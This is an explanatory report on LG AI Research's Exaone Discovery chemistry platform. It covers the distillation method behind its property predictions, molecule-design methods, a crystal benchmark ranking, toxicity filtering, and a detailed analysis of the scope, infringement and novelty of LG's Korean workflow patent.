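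*3D Denoisers are Good 2D Teachers* (Cho, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to get part of the benefit without those calculations. LG calls this paper the foundation of its cosmetics project, and the lab presented it in 2025 at AAAI, a major AI conference. The method trains two networks, a "teacher" that works with 3D coordinates and a "student" that receives only the flat graph.

The teacher learns from 3.7 million molecules in a public dataset, each with the coordinates of its lowest-energy shape. The training program moves every atom a small random distance, and the teacher has to predict the movements:

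moved position = original position + σ × random noise

The constant σ sets the size of the movements. The method doesn't require measured properties for these molecules, so it can use far more of them than ordinary training. It also teaches the network some physics. In a molecule's lowest-energy shape, the forces on each atom balance, and an atom that moves away is pulled back roughly as if by a spring. Predicting how far an atom has moved is therefore similar to predicting the force on it.

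The student then receives the flat graphs of the same molecules and learns to reproduce the teacher's internal description of each one. This transfer from one network to another is called distillation. The researchers tried matching the description of the whole molecule and matching the description of each atom. Matching each atom was harder to learn but carried over better to molecules the student had not seen.

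After that, the teacher is no longer needed. The researchers fine-tune the student on whatever measurements they have of the property they want to predict. For a new molecule, the student needs only the atoms and bonds, which structure recognition can extract from a drawing in a paper.

#### How much it helps

Cho and colleagues used 14 datasets to compare the student with the same kind of network trained from scratch. The better version of the student performed better on 13 of them. The average improvement was 8.8% on the ten public benchmarks and 36.9% on the four datasets of physical properties: melting point, boiling point, refractive index and how a substance divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol. The error on the last of these was 56% lower.

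The most useful result for LG may be that the student, with a tenth of the training data, did about as well as the network trained from scratch on all of it. This held for all four physical properties and for four of the ten benchmarks. A cosmetics project with a few hundred measurements could gain a lot from needing less data.

The 36.9% figure probably overstates the benefit for new kinds of molecules. The researchers divided the four physical datasets at random but used scaffold splits for the ten benchmarks, where the gains were smaller. The two groups of datasets also use partly different measures of accuracy, so the way the data was split may not explain the whole difference in gains.

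Predictions can still have large errors for solubility, one of the properties LG wanted to improve in its cosmetic ingredient. On a public dataset of solubility in water, the student reduced the RMSE from 1.05 to 0.93. The scale is logarithmic, so an error of 0.93 means the prediction is too high or too low by a factor of about 8.5. Solubilities vary by many powers of ten, so the model can still separate substances that dissolve easily from those that barely dissolve, but it would be poor at choosing between two similar candidates. LG's model for the cosmetics project may have done better if it had measurements of closely related substances.

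The results against 3DInfomax, an earlier method that also gives a 2D model some 3D information, are less clear. The student model did 15.8% better on the ten benchmarks, but 3DInfomax often did worse on them than a model with no pretraining. The two methods were roughly level on a separate collection of quantum properties.

Molecule size may also limit the method. The molecules used to train the teacher averaged 14.1 atoms, not counting hydrogen. Two benchmarks whose molecules averaged about 34 atoms showed relatively little gain, and Cho and colleagues suspect that the difference in size was too great. Many drugs and some cosmetic ingredients have well over 14 atoms, so LG would need to check the method on molecules of the size it intends to use.

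### Proposing new molecules

Accurate prediction is enough to rank an existing list of candidates, but not to propose new ones. According to 황 (2026), in *LG, 산업 현장 파고드는 '전문가 AI' 공개⋯자율공장 정조준*, LG presented Exaone Discovery in September 2026 as a model that designs substances and predicts the results of synthesis. LG has not identified which design method the platform uses, but LG AI Research's undated recruitment page, *Materials Intelligence Lab*, describes several methods that the lab uses.

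One is the variational autoencoder, or VAE. It compresses each known molecule into a point in a space of numbers and learns to turn points back into molecules. Decoding a point between two known molecules may then produce a new molecule that resembles both. Another is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network generates examples and a second classifies examples as real or generated, until the generated ones are hard to tell from real ones. Both methods produce plausible molecules, but not for any particular purpose. The lab therefore adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the generator when a property predictor gives its molecule a good score.

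The lab also uses a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate molecules, keeps the best, and makes new ones by combining and altering them. If a chemist wants an ingredient that dissolves in water and doesn't irritate the skin, the program might add an oxygen-containing group to a promising molecule, rerun the predictors, and keep the change if predicted solubility improves without a rise in predicted irritation. After many generations, the candidates should be much closer to the target, at least according to the predictors.

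This dependence on the predictors is a serious weakness. A search through millions of structures finds molecules with good properties, but it also finds molecules whose properties the predictor overestimates, and these errors are overrepresented among the highest scores. The problem grows as the search moves away from the training data, because predictions are least reliable far from that data, which is also where the most original molecules are. More computing power can make the problem worse, since a more thorough search finds more of the predictor's errors.

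The lab addresses this with experiments, which it chooses using Bayesian optimisation. This method considers both a candidate's predicted value and the uncertainty of the prediction. It may recommend testing a molecule with a mediocre score if the result would greatly improve the model's predictions for an unexplored group of structures. The lab updates the model with each result before choosing the next test. LG's planned autonomous laboratory, as Nam describes it, would follow a similar cycle.

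### Estimating whether anyone can make it

Design programs can easily propose molecules that are stable in theory but extremely difficult to make, so a screening tool needs to estimate how easy each one would be to synthesize. LG AI Research says it predicts this from the molecule's structure alone. It does not explain how, but such models commonly look for features that make synthesis harder, such as unusual ring systems, and for fragments that occur often in molecules chemists have already made. The calculation is fast enough to run on every candidate.

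A more informative approach is to plan the synthesis. The computer works backwards from the molecule, breaking one bond at a time, until it reaches chemicals that a laboratory can buy. It can also work forwards and predict what given ingredients will produce. LG's phrase "predicting synthesis results" suggests the forward approach, and its 2023 demonstration included such a step. LG has published no accuracy figures for this part of Exaone Discovery, so outsiders cannot tell how often the molecules it rates as easy to make actually are.

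Both approaches overestimate how often reactions will work because the available data contain few failures. Chemists usually publish only the reactions that worked. A model may also predict the right product but miss a low yield or a purification step too expensive for a shampoo. An autonomous laboratory could help by recording its failures along with its successes.

### Towards a single model for chemistry

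Recent patent applications suggest that LG is moving from a separate model for each property to a general one. IPQwery lists an international application, filed in December 2025, for a molecular foundation model, a large model that learns from broad data and then handles many tasks. It would learn from molecules represented as text and as graphs. Its tasks would include predicting reactions and properties, and describing molecules in ordinary language.

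Automatic descriptions of molecules tend to be repetitive, because nearly every organic molecule contains carbon and many contain rings. LG's patent application proposes using statistical rarity to identify each molecule's distinctive features, such as an uncommon ring. A chemist would learn more from descriptions of these features, which could also give the model better training text.

A second application, filed eight days later, covers storing and comparing large numbers of molecules. The software finds the largest structure that two molecules share, merges the two graphs around it and tags every atom with the molecule it came from. It also checks that no atom in the merged graph has an impossible number of bonds. Candidates in a search often differ by only a small group of atoms, so this could avoid storing the same structure many times.

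The most interesting filing for molecule design is a US application from March 2026. Its abstract describes a "multi-tasking model" without mentioning molecules, but all five inventors worked on the multitask version of GATE. The system turns a user's requirements into a small set of numbers, improves those numbers with a genetic algorithm, and expands the result into a form the model can use. It also estimates how hard the request is and suggests changes that would make it easier. If LG applied this to chemistry, a researcher who asked for an unrealistic combination of properties could get a warning and an alternative.

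These documents show what LG wants to protect and probably what its researchers have been working on, but not whether Exaone Discovery uses any of it. IPQwery marks the two international filings as "in force", but an international application is only a step towards seeking patents in individual countries.

### Second place in a test of crystals

In July 2026 LG AI Research announced that its technology for generating materials ranked second in the world on LeMat-GenBench, a public benchmark. The company did not give the score or name the model. The Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Exaone Innovation Cases at the World's Leading Machine Learning Conference* (2026) said the technology was newly introduced and ranked second overall. The model may be the one in "Multimodal crystal flow", a February 2026 paper cited in *OxiGen* (2026), a study of crystal generation. The February paper's four authors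 include Sehui Han, who heads LG's materials lab, but nothing confirms that its model is the ranked one.

The benchmark, *LeMat-GenBench* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025), covers inorganic crystals, in which atoms repeat in a regular three-dimensional pattern, as in table salt. Each model generates a sample of structures, typically 2,500. Software first discards the impossible ones, such as those with atoms less than 0.7 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) or with electric charges that cannot balance.

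The benchmark tests the remaining structures for uniqueness, novelty and stability. *Framework-Conditional Open Materials Generation* (2026) defines a structure as unique if it doesn't repeat another in the sample, and novel if it is absent from a reference database of about five million structures. Stability depends on whether the crystal could lower its energy by separating into other known materials. The gap between its energy and that of the lowest-energy alternative is the "energy above the hull". A crystal is stable if this gap is zero or less, and the benchmark classes it as metastable if the gap is above zero but no more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom.

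By default, LeMaterial's public leaderboard, *LeMat-GenBench*, ranks models by adding the percentage of their structures that are stable, unique and novel to the percentage that are metastable, unique and novel, so a metastable crystal counts as much as a stable one. Betala and colleagues compared 12 models and found that greater stability tended to come with less novelty and diversity, and that no model was best at everything.

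LG's rank may also be out of date. In November 2026, LeMaterial recalculated all the energy-based scores with a corrected set of models, which could have changed the order, and newer entries may have overtaken LG's.

Even a current second place would be weak evidence of performance on cosmetics or drugs. A typical cosmetic ingredient or drug is a separate organic molecule whose usefulness depends on how it behaves in water, skin or the body, which the benchmark doesn't measure. The benchmark's definition of stability also fits such molecules poorly. Ethanol would have lower energy if it broke down into methane, carbon and water, but it keeps for years in a closed bottle because the reaction is far too slow at room temperature.

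Betala and colleagues also tested only unconditional generation, in which a model produces any plausible structure, and left design for a particular property to later versions. A chemist looking for a battery material, for example, would care about how well it conducts ions. The benchmark calculates energies with machine-learning models, so nobody has to make any of the crystals. Han said the ranking shows that LG's AI is among the best at "discovering practical new materials", which goes well beyond what the benchmark tests. The result is more relevant to LG's work on battery and semiconductor materials, many of which are inorganic crystals.

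### Filtering out harmful substances

LG says its cosmetics review checked whether candidates would generate anything harmful. In principle, this is another property prediction, with the platform dropping candidates whose predicted toxicity is above some limit. LG does not explain in its announcements which kinds of harm the filter covers, what the limit is or how often the filter is wrong.

The best available evidence is the paper behind the cosmetics project, because it includes four public datasets on toxicity and side effects. Cho and colleagues measured accuracy with the ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen harmful substance a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

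| Dataset | What it records | Trained from scratch | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21 | Laboratory tests of toxic effects | 0.722 | 0.756 |
| ToxCast | A wider range of laboratory tests | 0.633 | 0.648 |
| SIDER | Side effects of marketed drugs | 0.601 | 0.626 |
| ClinTox | Toxicity of drugs in clinical trials | 0.683 | 0.676 |

Each figure is the best result for that type of model. The improvements are small, and on ClinTox the student did slightly worse. Even on Tox21, it would rank about one pair in four in the wrong order. These are hard tests on unfamiliar cores, and LG may have better data and models for skin irritation than for these effects. But the published results give no reason to think the filter could replace safety testing.

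Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are harmful, and a filter catches 80% of them while wrongly rejecting 20% of the harmless ones. Of the 770 molecules that pass, 10 are harmful, so the harmful share falls from 5% to 1.3%. That reduction is useful before laboratory tests, but the filter also rejects 190 harmless molecules, one of which might have been the best ingredient.

Toxicity is especially difficult to predict for unfamiliar molecules because a small change in structure can make a large difference. Methanol has one fewer carbon atom than ethanol, yet a small amount can cause blindness. Most of the damage comes from formic acid, which the body makes from methanol, so a filter that examined only the original molecule could miss the danger. A new substance may also cause a type of harm absent from the training data. Good systems flag molecules that are very different from their training data,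 so that users don't mistake a low toxicity score for evidence of safety. LG has not said whether Exaone Discovery does this.

Toxicity prediction can also be misused, because a model that helps chemists avoid harmful molecules could help someone look for them. The risk increases when the same system can design new structures and suggest how to make them. A person trying to make a weapon would still need materials, equipment and skill, and many of the predictions would be wrong. Developers can reduce the risk by restricting access, refusing requests for harmful substances and keeping records so that staff can investigate suspicious use. LG mentions no safeguard against such misuse in its public descriptions of Exaone Discovery, although it may have unpublished internal controls.

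## What does the patent cover, and would a rival need a licence?

LG has patented the sequence of steps that connects reading, prediction and design. If LG has described its patent claims accurately, a company that carries out the whole sequence in South Korea probably needs a licence, but one that leaves out a step probably does not, even if its users ask an AI questions in ordinary language. LG publicly takes a considerably broader view of what the patent covers.

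LG summarised the claims in its announcement but did not quote them. A single word in a claim can decide a case, so any conclusions about infringement are provisional.

### The patent's date and its US counterpart

Korean patents are numbered consecutively, so the number of LG's patent, 2869378, gives a rough date. A Samsung patent, *METHOD AND APPARATUS FOR GENERATING CHEMICAL STRUCTURE* (권, 강 and colleagues, 2026), is number 2963337 and was published on 8 May 2026. LG's patent is about 94,000 numbers earlier, and South Korea grants something like 130,000 patents a year, so the patent office probably registered LG's in the second half of 2025, some months before LG announced it.

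IPQwery lists a US application, "Answer generation method and system", that is probably the counterpart of the Korean patent. LG Management Development Institute filed it on 19 January 2026, and the US patent office published it on 21 May. It names Rodrigo Hormazabal, Paul Bertens and Sehui Han as inventors. IPQwery's August listing shows the application as pending, and LG cannot enforce a pending application.

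The abstract describes software that extracts several pieces of content from a document and stores them. When a user asks a question, the software finds the relevant stored content, feeds it to a model that predicts chemical reactions, and uses the output to write an answer. This is close to LG's description of the Korean patent, but that similarity is the only evidence linking the two.

Unlike LG's summary, the US abstract does not mention labels, the design of experiments or the prediction of new substances. An abstract does not define a patent's scope, and the US claims may contain all three. But if the Korean claims are as short as the US abstract, they would cover more rivals than LG's summary suggests. A rival can avoid a claim by leaving out any one of its elements, so a shorter claim is usually harder to avoid.

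The US dates also help narrow down the date of the first filing, which is the most important missing fact. The US office normally publishes an application 18 months after the earliest filing date the applicant relies on. This one appeared after only four months, so it very probably relies on an earlier application from before late November 2024. If LG used the international system, which usually allows 30 months to enter the United States, that first application would date from no earlier than about mid-July 2023.

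Exactly 30 months before the US filing was 19 July 2023, the day LG first showed the conversational version of Exaone Discovery. Companies often file just before they present an invention and then use nearly all the time allowed for foreign filings, so that day is a good guess for the date of the first filing, but only a guess. A gap of even a few weeks between the filing and the demonstration could affect whether the invention counts as new.

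LG has also applied for patents on individual parts of the process. IPQwery lists a US application for the method that teaches a flat model about three-dimensional shape, and another for predicting several properties with one model. Two international applications cover document understanding, and their inventors include the three people who introduced MolMole. Another covers predicting the impurities a reaction will produce. A rival that avoids the workflow patent could still need a licence for one of these methods if LG obtains the patent on it.

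### One question, step by step

Suppose a chemist at a cosmetics company opens an old patent on skin-care ingredients. The third molecule in it is salicylic acid, which is common in acne creams. She asks what she would get by reacting m3 with 2-ethylhexanol, an alcohol with eight carbon atoms. In the order that LG describes, the system would do the following:

1. It extracts the molecular structures from the document. Software such as Jo and colleagues' MolMole can turn the drawing of salicylic acid into the SMILES string OC(=O)c1ccccc1O, in which the small letters stand for the carbon atoms of the ring.
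2. It gives each structure a label and stores the two together. Salicylic acid becomes m3.
3. It works out which label the question refers to. The chemist typed "m3", so this is easy. If she had asked about "the acid in the second figure", the software would have to infer that she meant m3.
4. It designs an experiment. It might suggest heating the two substances with an acid catalyst and removing the water that forms.
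5. It predicts the resulting substance, in this case 2-ethylhexyl salicylate, a known sunscreen ingredient. In a real search it would go on to less familiar molecules, perhaps by pairing m3 with other alcohols and predicting which product would suit the cream best.

The labels save the chemist some typing and also help avoid copying errors. A language model that has to copy a long SMILES string can drop or change a character and so describe a different molecule. With labels, the language model only has to produce "m3", and ordinary software can look up the stored structure and pass it to the chemistry model unchanged. LG has not given this as its reason for using labels.

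The third step could also mean that the system predicts whichever property the researcher asks about. Asia Business Daily describes the step as "predicting specific labels based on researchers' queries", and in machine learning a label is often the value that a model has to predict, such as a molecule's toxicity. But the same article uses "labels" for tags such as "m3" and "m5", which makes the earlier reading more likely. The Korean text of the claim should show which is correct, and the answer could affect rivals that predict properties.

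### LG's argument for a licence

A representative told Financial News that a licence agreement with LG AI Research is "essential" for using a system in which researchers question an AI colleague and check the results. Taken literally, that description would include almost any chatbot for chemists.

The first of LG's two arguments for the statement is that a rival cannot avoid the patent by improving an algorithm. This is probably right for a system that keeps the whole sequence. If a claim requires software to extract structures from a document, it normally makes no difference how accurate the software is, or whether it detects atoms one by one or writes out a string.

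LG's second argument is that a rival's users would still have to enter structures by hand. LG thereby concedes that a rival could avoid the patent by using manual entry. Such a system could still take questions in natural language and return predictions, and LG says that kind of system needs a licence. The two statements are compatible only if LG means that a rival needs a licence to match Exaone Discovery's convenience.

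A "blocking patent" usually means a patent that others would infringe by using their own inventions, including improvements they have patented themselves. A patent lets its owner exclude others from using an invention, but it does not give the owner permission to use it, because someone else may hold a patent on part of it.

LG could face this problem too. Samsung Electronics and a body attached to Sungkyunkwan University own a patent with 18 claims on an invention described by 권 and colleagues. The invention uses an encoder to compress a description of a molecule and a decoder to produce a new description, from which it generates a new structure. LG's materials lab uses variational autoencoders, which work in broadly this way. Whether LG infringes depends on the claims and on how the lab's models work. Two companies in this position often license their patents to each other.

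### Three hypothetical rivals

Under Article 97 of the Korean Patent Act, a patent's claims determine what it protects. Infringement normally requires using every element of a claim, so copying four steps out of five is usually lawful, however important those four are.

A rival also can't avoid infringement by making a trivial substitution. Since a decision in 2000, the Supreme Court has treated a replacement as equivalent to the original element if it solves the problem on the same principle, has substantially the same effect, and would have occurred easily to a skilled person. Renaming the molecules m1, m2 and m3 as "A", "B" and "C" would not help. But LG could not use this rule to recover anything it gave up to get the patent granted, so its correspondence with the examiner may be as important as the claims.

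The table gives the likely result for the three rivals, and for a fourth included to show how much the result depends on the wording. These results assume that every independent claim (one that does not build on another claim) contains all the elements in the column.

| Rival's system | Claims follow LG's description | Claims follow the US abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every step | Infringes | Infringes if it uses a reaction-prediction model |
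| Has users paste in SMILES | Probably does not infringe | Probably does not infringe |
| Reads documents and predicts properties, but designs no experiment | Probably does not infringe | Probably does not infringe |
| Reads documents and predicts reactions, but proposes no new substances | Probably does not infringe | Probably infringes |

#### The rival that copies every step

A Korean software company that wrote its own code, trained its own models and sold a system that performs all five steps would infringe even if its engineers had never heard of LG. Patent law, unlike copyright, does not require copying. The company's defences would be that the patent is invalid or that it has a right to continue what it was doing before the patent.

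Article 103 gives such a right to anyone who had independently made the invention and was already using it, or preparing to use it, in a business in Korea when the patent owner filed. They may continue without paying, but only within the scope of that existing business. If LG filed in mid-2023, few companies are likely to qualify, because tools for questioning an AI about documents were only beginning to spread then.

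A company that loses an infringement case can be ordered to stop infringing and to pay damages. If the infringement was deliberate, the court may award up to five times the loss. LG's publicity could make it harder for a competitor in the same field to claim it didn't know about the patent, but a letter identifying the patent and the product would be much better evidence that it knew.

#### The rival whose users paste in SMILES

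The second company offers a chat window. A researcher pastes in the SMILES string for salicylic acid, asks the same question and gets the same answer. The system has not extracted a structure from an unstructured document, so the first element is missing. It has probably not assigned a label either.

LG could argue that pasting is equivalent to extraction, but this would be difficult because a person does the work and the system has nothing in place of the missing step. LG has also said in a press statement that its invention frees researchers from the inconvenience of manual entry. That statement doesn't bind LG as its correspondence with the patent office might, but a rival's lawyer would certainly quote it.

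Copying a string from a database takes a few seconds, so the loss of convenience is small for someone interested in one molecule. But that loss makes the system almost useless for someone with a thousand scanned patents, and LG's claim about convenience is fair in that case.

The rival might therefore offer a separate program that converts drawings to SMILES. It would have a reasonable defence if users really choose between several such programs and transfer the results themselves. But if a button sends every structure straight from one program to the other, a court may well treat the two programs as a single system.

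A chemical database offers a better way around the patent. Its owner has already collected the structures, so when a researcher asks about a substance by name, the AI can retrieve its structure without reading a document. Someone may have originally extracted some of those structures from drawings, but the researcher does not repeat that step. Such a system could be nearly as convenient as LG's for known molecules, but it would not help with a drawing that no database has indexed.

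#### The rival that designs no experiment

The third company's software reads a patent, labels the molecules and predicts whether m3 will irritate skin. It doesn't suggest how to make anything. If LG's description is accurate and each independent claim requires designing an experiment, the software doesn't infringe.

This is the least certain of the three cases. A patent can have several independent claims, and LG's summary may combine features from different ones. A claim covering only extraction, labelling and prediction would apply to this company. "Designing an experiment" might also mean something as modest as choosing which prediction to run, though a court would look at how the patent uses the phrase.

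The US abstract is less of a problem for this rival because it requires a model that predicts chemical reactions. A model that produces a skin irritation score would not ordinarily count as one, even though irritation involves reactions in the body.

#### Clicking on a drawing, or using a general model

Two other designs could keep most of the convenience. In the first, the researcher clicks on a drawing instead of naming it. The software then doesn't need to work out which molecule the question is about, so it may lack LG's third element. LG would answer that the program must give each structure an internal identifier and that a click selects that identifier. Exaone Discovery lets users select structures directly, so LG may have written a claim that covers this.

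The other way around the patent is to use a general-purpose AI model that receives the page as an image. It might answer a question about "the acid in the second figure" without ever producing a list of molecules or assigning labels. LG would then have to show that something inside the neural network amounts to those steps, which would be very hard. Such models still misread many chemical drawings, so a company that wants reliable answers has a reason to add a separate recognition program, which would bring its system closer to the claims. This approach should become more attractive as general models improve.

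### The software company and its customer

LG says the patent claims both methods and systems, which affects whom LG can sue. Whoever performs the method infringes a method claim, and that may be the customer's chemists. Under a system claim, LG could also sue the company that builds or sells the system.

Korean law also covers offering a patented method for others to use, but only if the person making the offer knows that the use would infringe. Article 127 covers supplying something that is useful only for carrying out a patented method. A general chatbot has many other uses, so its supplier would probably not be liable under this article. The supplier of a program built solely to carry out LG's method would be at greater risk.

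Companies might also split the steps so that none of them performs the whole method. For example, a customer could extract and label the molecules on its own computers and send only m3's structure to another company for prediction. A court might still hold the two jointly responsible if they planned the arrangement together or one controlled the other, but independent companies would have a much stronger defence.

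### Territory and term

A Korean patent has effect only in South Korea, so a laboratory in Germany may run the entire workflow unless LG obtains a patent that covers Germany. 황 counts 594 foreign applications by the institute, but that figure covers all its inventions. The likely US counterpart is pending, and LG has not announced patents on the workflow in Europe, Japan or China. LG can't add countries once the time limits for foreign applications, which run from the first filing, have passed.

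Cloud services make it harder to tell where a method is used. A chemist in Seoul might upload a document to a server in Singapore that performs every step and returns the answer. Korean courts have not clearly decided whether that counts as using the method in South Korea. In a 2019 case about a medical device, the Supreme Court found infringement even though the final assembly was left for abroad, because the company had made all the main components in South Korea and only simple assembly remained. The chemist's case differs because nearly all the work happens abroad.

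Japan's Supreme Court went further in March 2025. In a dispute between the video companies Dwango and FC2, it held that a system could infringe a Japanese patent even though its servers were in the United States, because the users and the effects were in Japan. A Korean court could find this ruling persuasive but would not have to follow it.

The patent lasts until 20 years after the Korean filing date, provided LG pays the annual fees. If LG first filed in Korea between July 2023 and November 2024, the patent will expire between July 2043 and November 2044. LG can sue only over use after registration. The patent's wording will probably matter more than its expiry date, because the technology changes quickly and researchers may well have stopped using this sequence of steps long before 2043.

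### Use inside a laboratory

Article 96 of the Patent Act exempts the use of a patented invention for research or experiments. Exaone Discovery is a research tool, so if the exemption were read broadly, any company looking for a new shampoo ingredient could say that it was doing research, and LG's patent would have very little value.

Most lawyers distinguish research on an invention from research with it. A competitor that runs the workflow to test or improve it is studying the invention and should be exempt. A cosmetics company that uses the workflow every day to screen ingredients is using it as a tool, much as it would use a patented microscope. The article does not state this distinction, and Korea has little case law on research tools, so LG's position is reasonable but not certain.

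Universities have an additional argument that they don't need a licence, because a Korean patent covers only use "as a business". A student's unpaid project is probably not covered, but a university laboratory that screens molecules under contract for a cosmetics company has a much weaker case.

Even when a company clearly needs a licence, LG may never find out. A finished face cream contains no trace of the software that helped choose its ingredients, and the company need not publish its methods. Commercial software is easier to check. LG can read the seller's documentation, watch a demonstration or buy a subscription, and could start by looking for screens that show molecules with labels such as "m3". The patent is therefore a more realistic threat to companies that sell such systems than to those that build them for their own chemists.

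LG would need some initial evidence to sue, such as a conference talk, a job advertisement or information from a former employee, but Korean procedure would then give it some help. Since 2019, a defendant that denies using the patented method in the way alleged has had to explain what it does instead. If it refuses without a good reason, the court may accept the patent owner's account. The court can also order the defendant to produce documents.

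### Does the patent reach a molecule found with it?

LG's patent probably doesn't cover products that a rival finds by using the workflow without permission. LG would like it to, because an excellent moisturiser sold for 15 years could be worth far more than a software licence.

The leading American case is *Bayer v. Housey*, which a US appeals court decided in 2003. Housey Pharmaceuticals owned patents on a way of testing whether a substance inhibits or activates a protein. It accused Bayer of using the tests abroad and bringing the resulting information, and a drug the tests had helped identify, into the United States. Housey relied on a law against importing products into the United States if they were made by a process patented there.

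The court rejected both parts of the argument. It held that the law covers manufactured physical goods, not information. It also held that a drug is "made by" a process only if the process is used in manufacturing it, so a test that merely helps to identify the drug does not count. The court observed that, on Housey's interpretation, a person might infringe just by entering the country knowing the information.

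LG's fifth step, as described, ends in a prediction. If an American court applied the reasoning in *Housey*, neither the prediction nor the moisturiser would be a product of LG's process. But *Housey* concerned imports, so a company that ran the workflow inside the United States after LG had obtained a patent there would still be liable for using the method, though not for every bottle it sold.

Korean law leads to a similar result through different rules. The Patent Act distinguishes between inventions of products, methods, and methods for manufacturing a product. Protection extends to things made by the method only in the third case. A workflow that ends with a computer's prediction looks like an ordinary method. The Korean Supreme Court does not seem to have ruled on a screening method of this kind.

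A 1999 decision by Japan's Supreme Court is the closest guide, because Japan's statute uses the same three categories. A manufacturer had used a patented method for measuring a drug's biological effect as part of its quality control. The court held that this was a method of measurement, not manufacture, so the patent owner could not stop the manufacturer from making and selling the drug. LG's case would be weaker, because the Japanese manufacturer was using the test during production, whereas a rival that had already found its moisturiser would not need to run LG's workflow again.

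A patent claim that ended with synthesising the predicted substance could change the result, because it would look more like a manufacturing method. A rival could still argue that the synthesis was ordinary chemistry and that the AI had contributed only the idea. LG's published description does not mention a synthesis step.

LG can patent the molecules it discovers itself, and such a patent covers the substance no matter how a competitor found it. It can also ask licensees to pay a reach-through royalty, which is a share of their sales of anything they find with the platform. The royalty would bind only companies that had agreed to it, and a company that could manage with pasted SMILES strings would have little reason to agree.

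### Licences and disputes so far

By early December 2026 LG had not announced a licence under the patent, and no lawsuit over it or challenge to it had become public. This is weak evidence about the patent's strength, because companies often keep licences confidential and LG has had at most about a year and a half to enforce the patent.

Elsevier uses LG's technology for reading molecules, but that is only the first step in the patented sequence, so the agreement is weak evidence of demand for a licence to the full sequence. LG may also prefer to sell its own systems. *LG AI연구원 "삼성도 원하면 '엑사원 태뷸러' 제공⋯누구와도 협력"* (황, 2026) reports that Hwayoung Lee, LG's head of AI business development, said in September that LG would be willing to supply Samsung and could work with anyone. Lee was answering a question about LG's industrial AI, chiefly Exaone Tabular, a model for tabular data, and there were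 no specific talks with Samsung. A customer that bought Exaone Discovery from LG would normally get permission to use it as part of the purchase, which is different from a licence to build a competing system.

One cheap opportunity to challenge the patent has passed. For six months after a Korean patent is officially published, anyone may ask the patent office's tribunal to cancel it based on earlier documents. If the office published LG's patent in the autumn of 2025, a competitor that first heard of it from the February announcement had only a few weeks or months left to file. A company with an interest in the matter can still seek to invalidate the patent.

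A rival that only wants to know whether its own product infringes can instead ask the same tribunal to rule that the product falls outside LG's claims. The ruling would not bind a court in a later infringement case, but courts take such decisions seriously. However, the rival would have to describe its product in detail, which could give LG evidence it would otherwise struggle to find.

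## Was the patented workflow new?

No system published before LG's filing is known to have performed all five steps that LG describes, so the workflow was probably new in the legal sense. It is much less clear that combining the steps was inventive, because other groups had already published each of them in some form. The filing date determines whether LG's own demonstration in July 2023 and a similar American system from 2024 count against the patent.

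### What an examiner asks

Article 29 of the Korean Patent Act sets separate tests for novelty and inventive step. An examiner can reject a claim for lack of novelty only if a single earlier document, product or public use contains every element of the claim. If one paper describes four of the five steps and another paper describes the fifth, the claim is still new.

For inventive step, the examiner may combine documents. The examiner usually starts from the closest earlier work, lists how the invention differs from it, and asks whether a person with ordinary skill in the field could easily have made those changes. A chain of known steps can pass this test. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that examiners must judge the elements of a claim as a connected whole, and may not call the chain obvious just because each element appears in some earlier document. There must also be a reason to combine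 them, such as a hint in one of the documents, a problem everyone in the field knew about, or the direction in which the field was already moving.

Suppose a laboratory connects a known balance to a known printer. The combination is probably obvious if the printer only prints the weight, because each device is doing what it always did. The case for a patent is stronger if the connection corrects an error that neither device could detect alone.

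The major countries examine AI inventions under their guidelines for computer-implemented inventions, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Under Korean guidance, using known AI methods for a task that people used to do by hand is generally considered routine, unless the invention has something specific about its data, training or processing. This is awkward for LG because it has promoted its invention mainly as a way to spare researchers manual entry.

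### Earlier systems, step by step

Software could extract molecules from documents long before LG had an AI institute. *System and method for the indexing of organic chemical structures* (Boyer, Coden and Cooper, 2011) describes an IBM invention, US patent 7,899,827, that works from chemical names in text but does not read drawings. It splits each name into fragments, identifies which parts of a molecule they stand for and how those parts connect, and indexes the result. Users can then search for documents that match both a piece of a structure and ordinary words.

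US patent 11,456,061, *Method for harvesting 3D chemical structures from file formats* (Karthikeyan and Vyas, 2022), belongs to India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research. It describes software that separates the molecular data from everything else in uneditable documents, such as PDFs, then extracts the three-dimensional coordinates, works out the bonds and checks the result against a library. The coordinates appear to come from printed lists, which chemists often put in the supplements to their papers, rather than from drawings.

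A challenger could cite anything these two patents describe, even if the patents don't claim it or are no longer in force. They count as prior art from when their applications were published, in September 2005 and July 2017, rather than from when they were granted, much later.

Other researchers had worked on interpreting chemists' questions rather than documents. *Question Answering System for Chemistry*, from 2021, presents software that classifies a question, identifies the substance it concerns and looks up the answer in knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. The training set contained 432,989 automatically generated questions of 11 types. Users had to name the substance because the system had no document to refer to.

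The language-model agents of 2023 went much further. Two groups released preprints that April, three months before LG's demonstration. ChemCrow, by Andres Bran and colleagues, connected GPT-4 to 13 chemistry tools, later 18. A chemist types a request, and the model chooses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. The tools can search the literature, convert a name to SMILES, predict the product of a reaction and plan a synthesis. Coscientist, by Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes (named later that year), searched the web and equipment manuals, designed experiments and wrote code for laboratory robots to run them. It carried out two well-known types of reaction that join carbon fragments.

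The table compares these systems with the steps LG describes. It also includes ChemSchematicResolver, an earlier program for reading labelled diagrams, and OpenChemIE, an American toolkit for extracting reactions from papers.

| System | Public since | Extracts structures from a document | Labels them | Connects a question to a molecule | Designs experiments | Predicts new substances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
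| Boyer and colleagues | 2005 | From names | Not described | No, keyword and structure search | No | No |
| Karthikeyan and Vyas | 2017 | From coordinates | Not described | No | No | No |
| ChemSchematicResolver | 2020 | From drawings | Uses the author's labels | No | No | No |
| *Question Answering System for Chemistry* | 2021 | No | No | Yes, by name | No | No |
| ChemCrow | April 2023 | No, searches text only | No | Yes, by name or SMILES | Yes | Yes, as reaction products |
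| Coscientist | April 2023 | No | No | Yes, by name | Yes, and runs them | No |
| LG's demonstration | July 2023 | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, method unstated | Unclear | Yes |
| OpenChemIE | April 2024 | From drawings | Uses the author's labels | No, but resolves labels in text | No | No |

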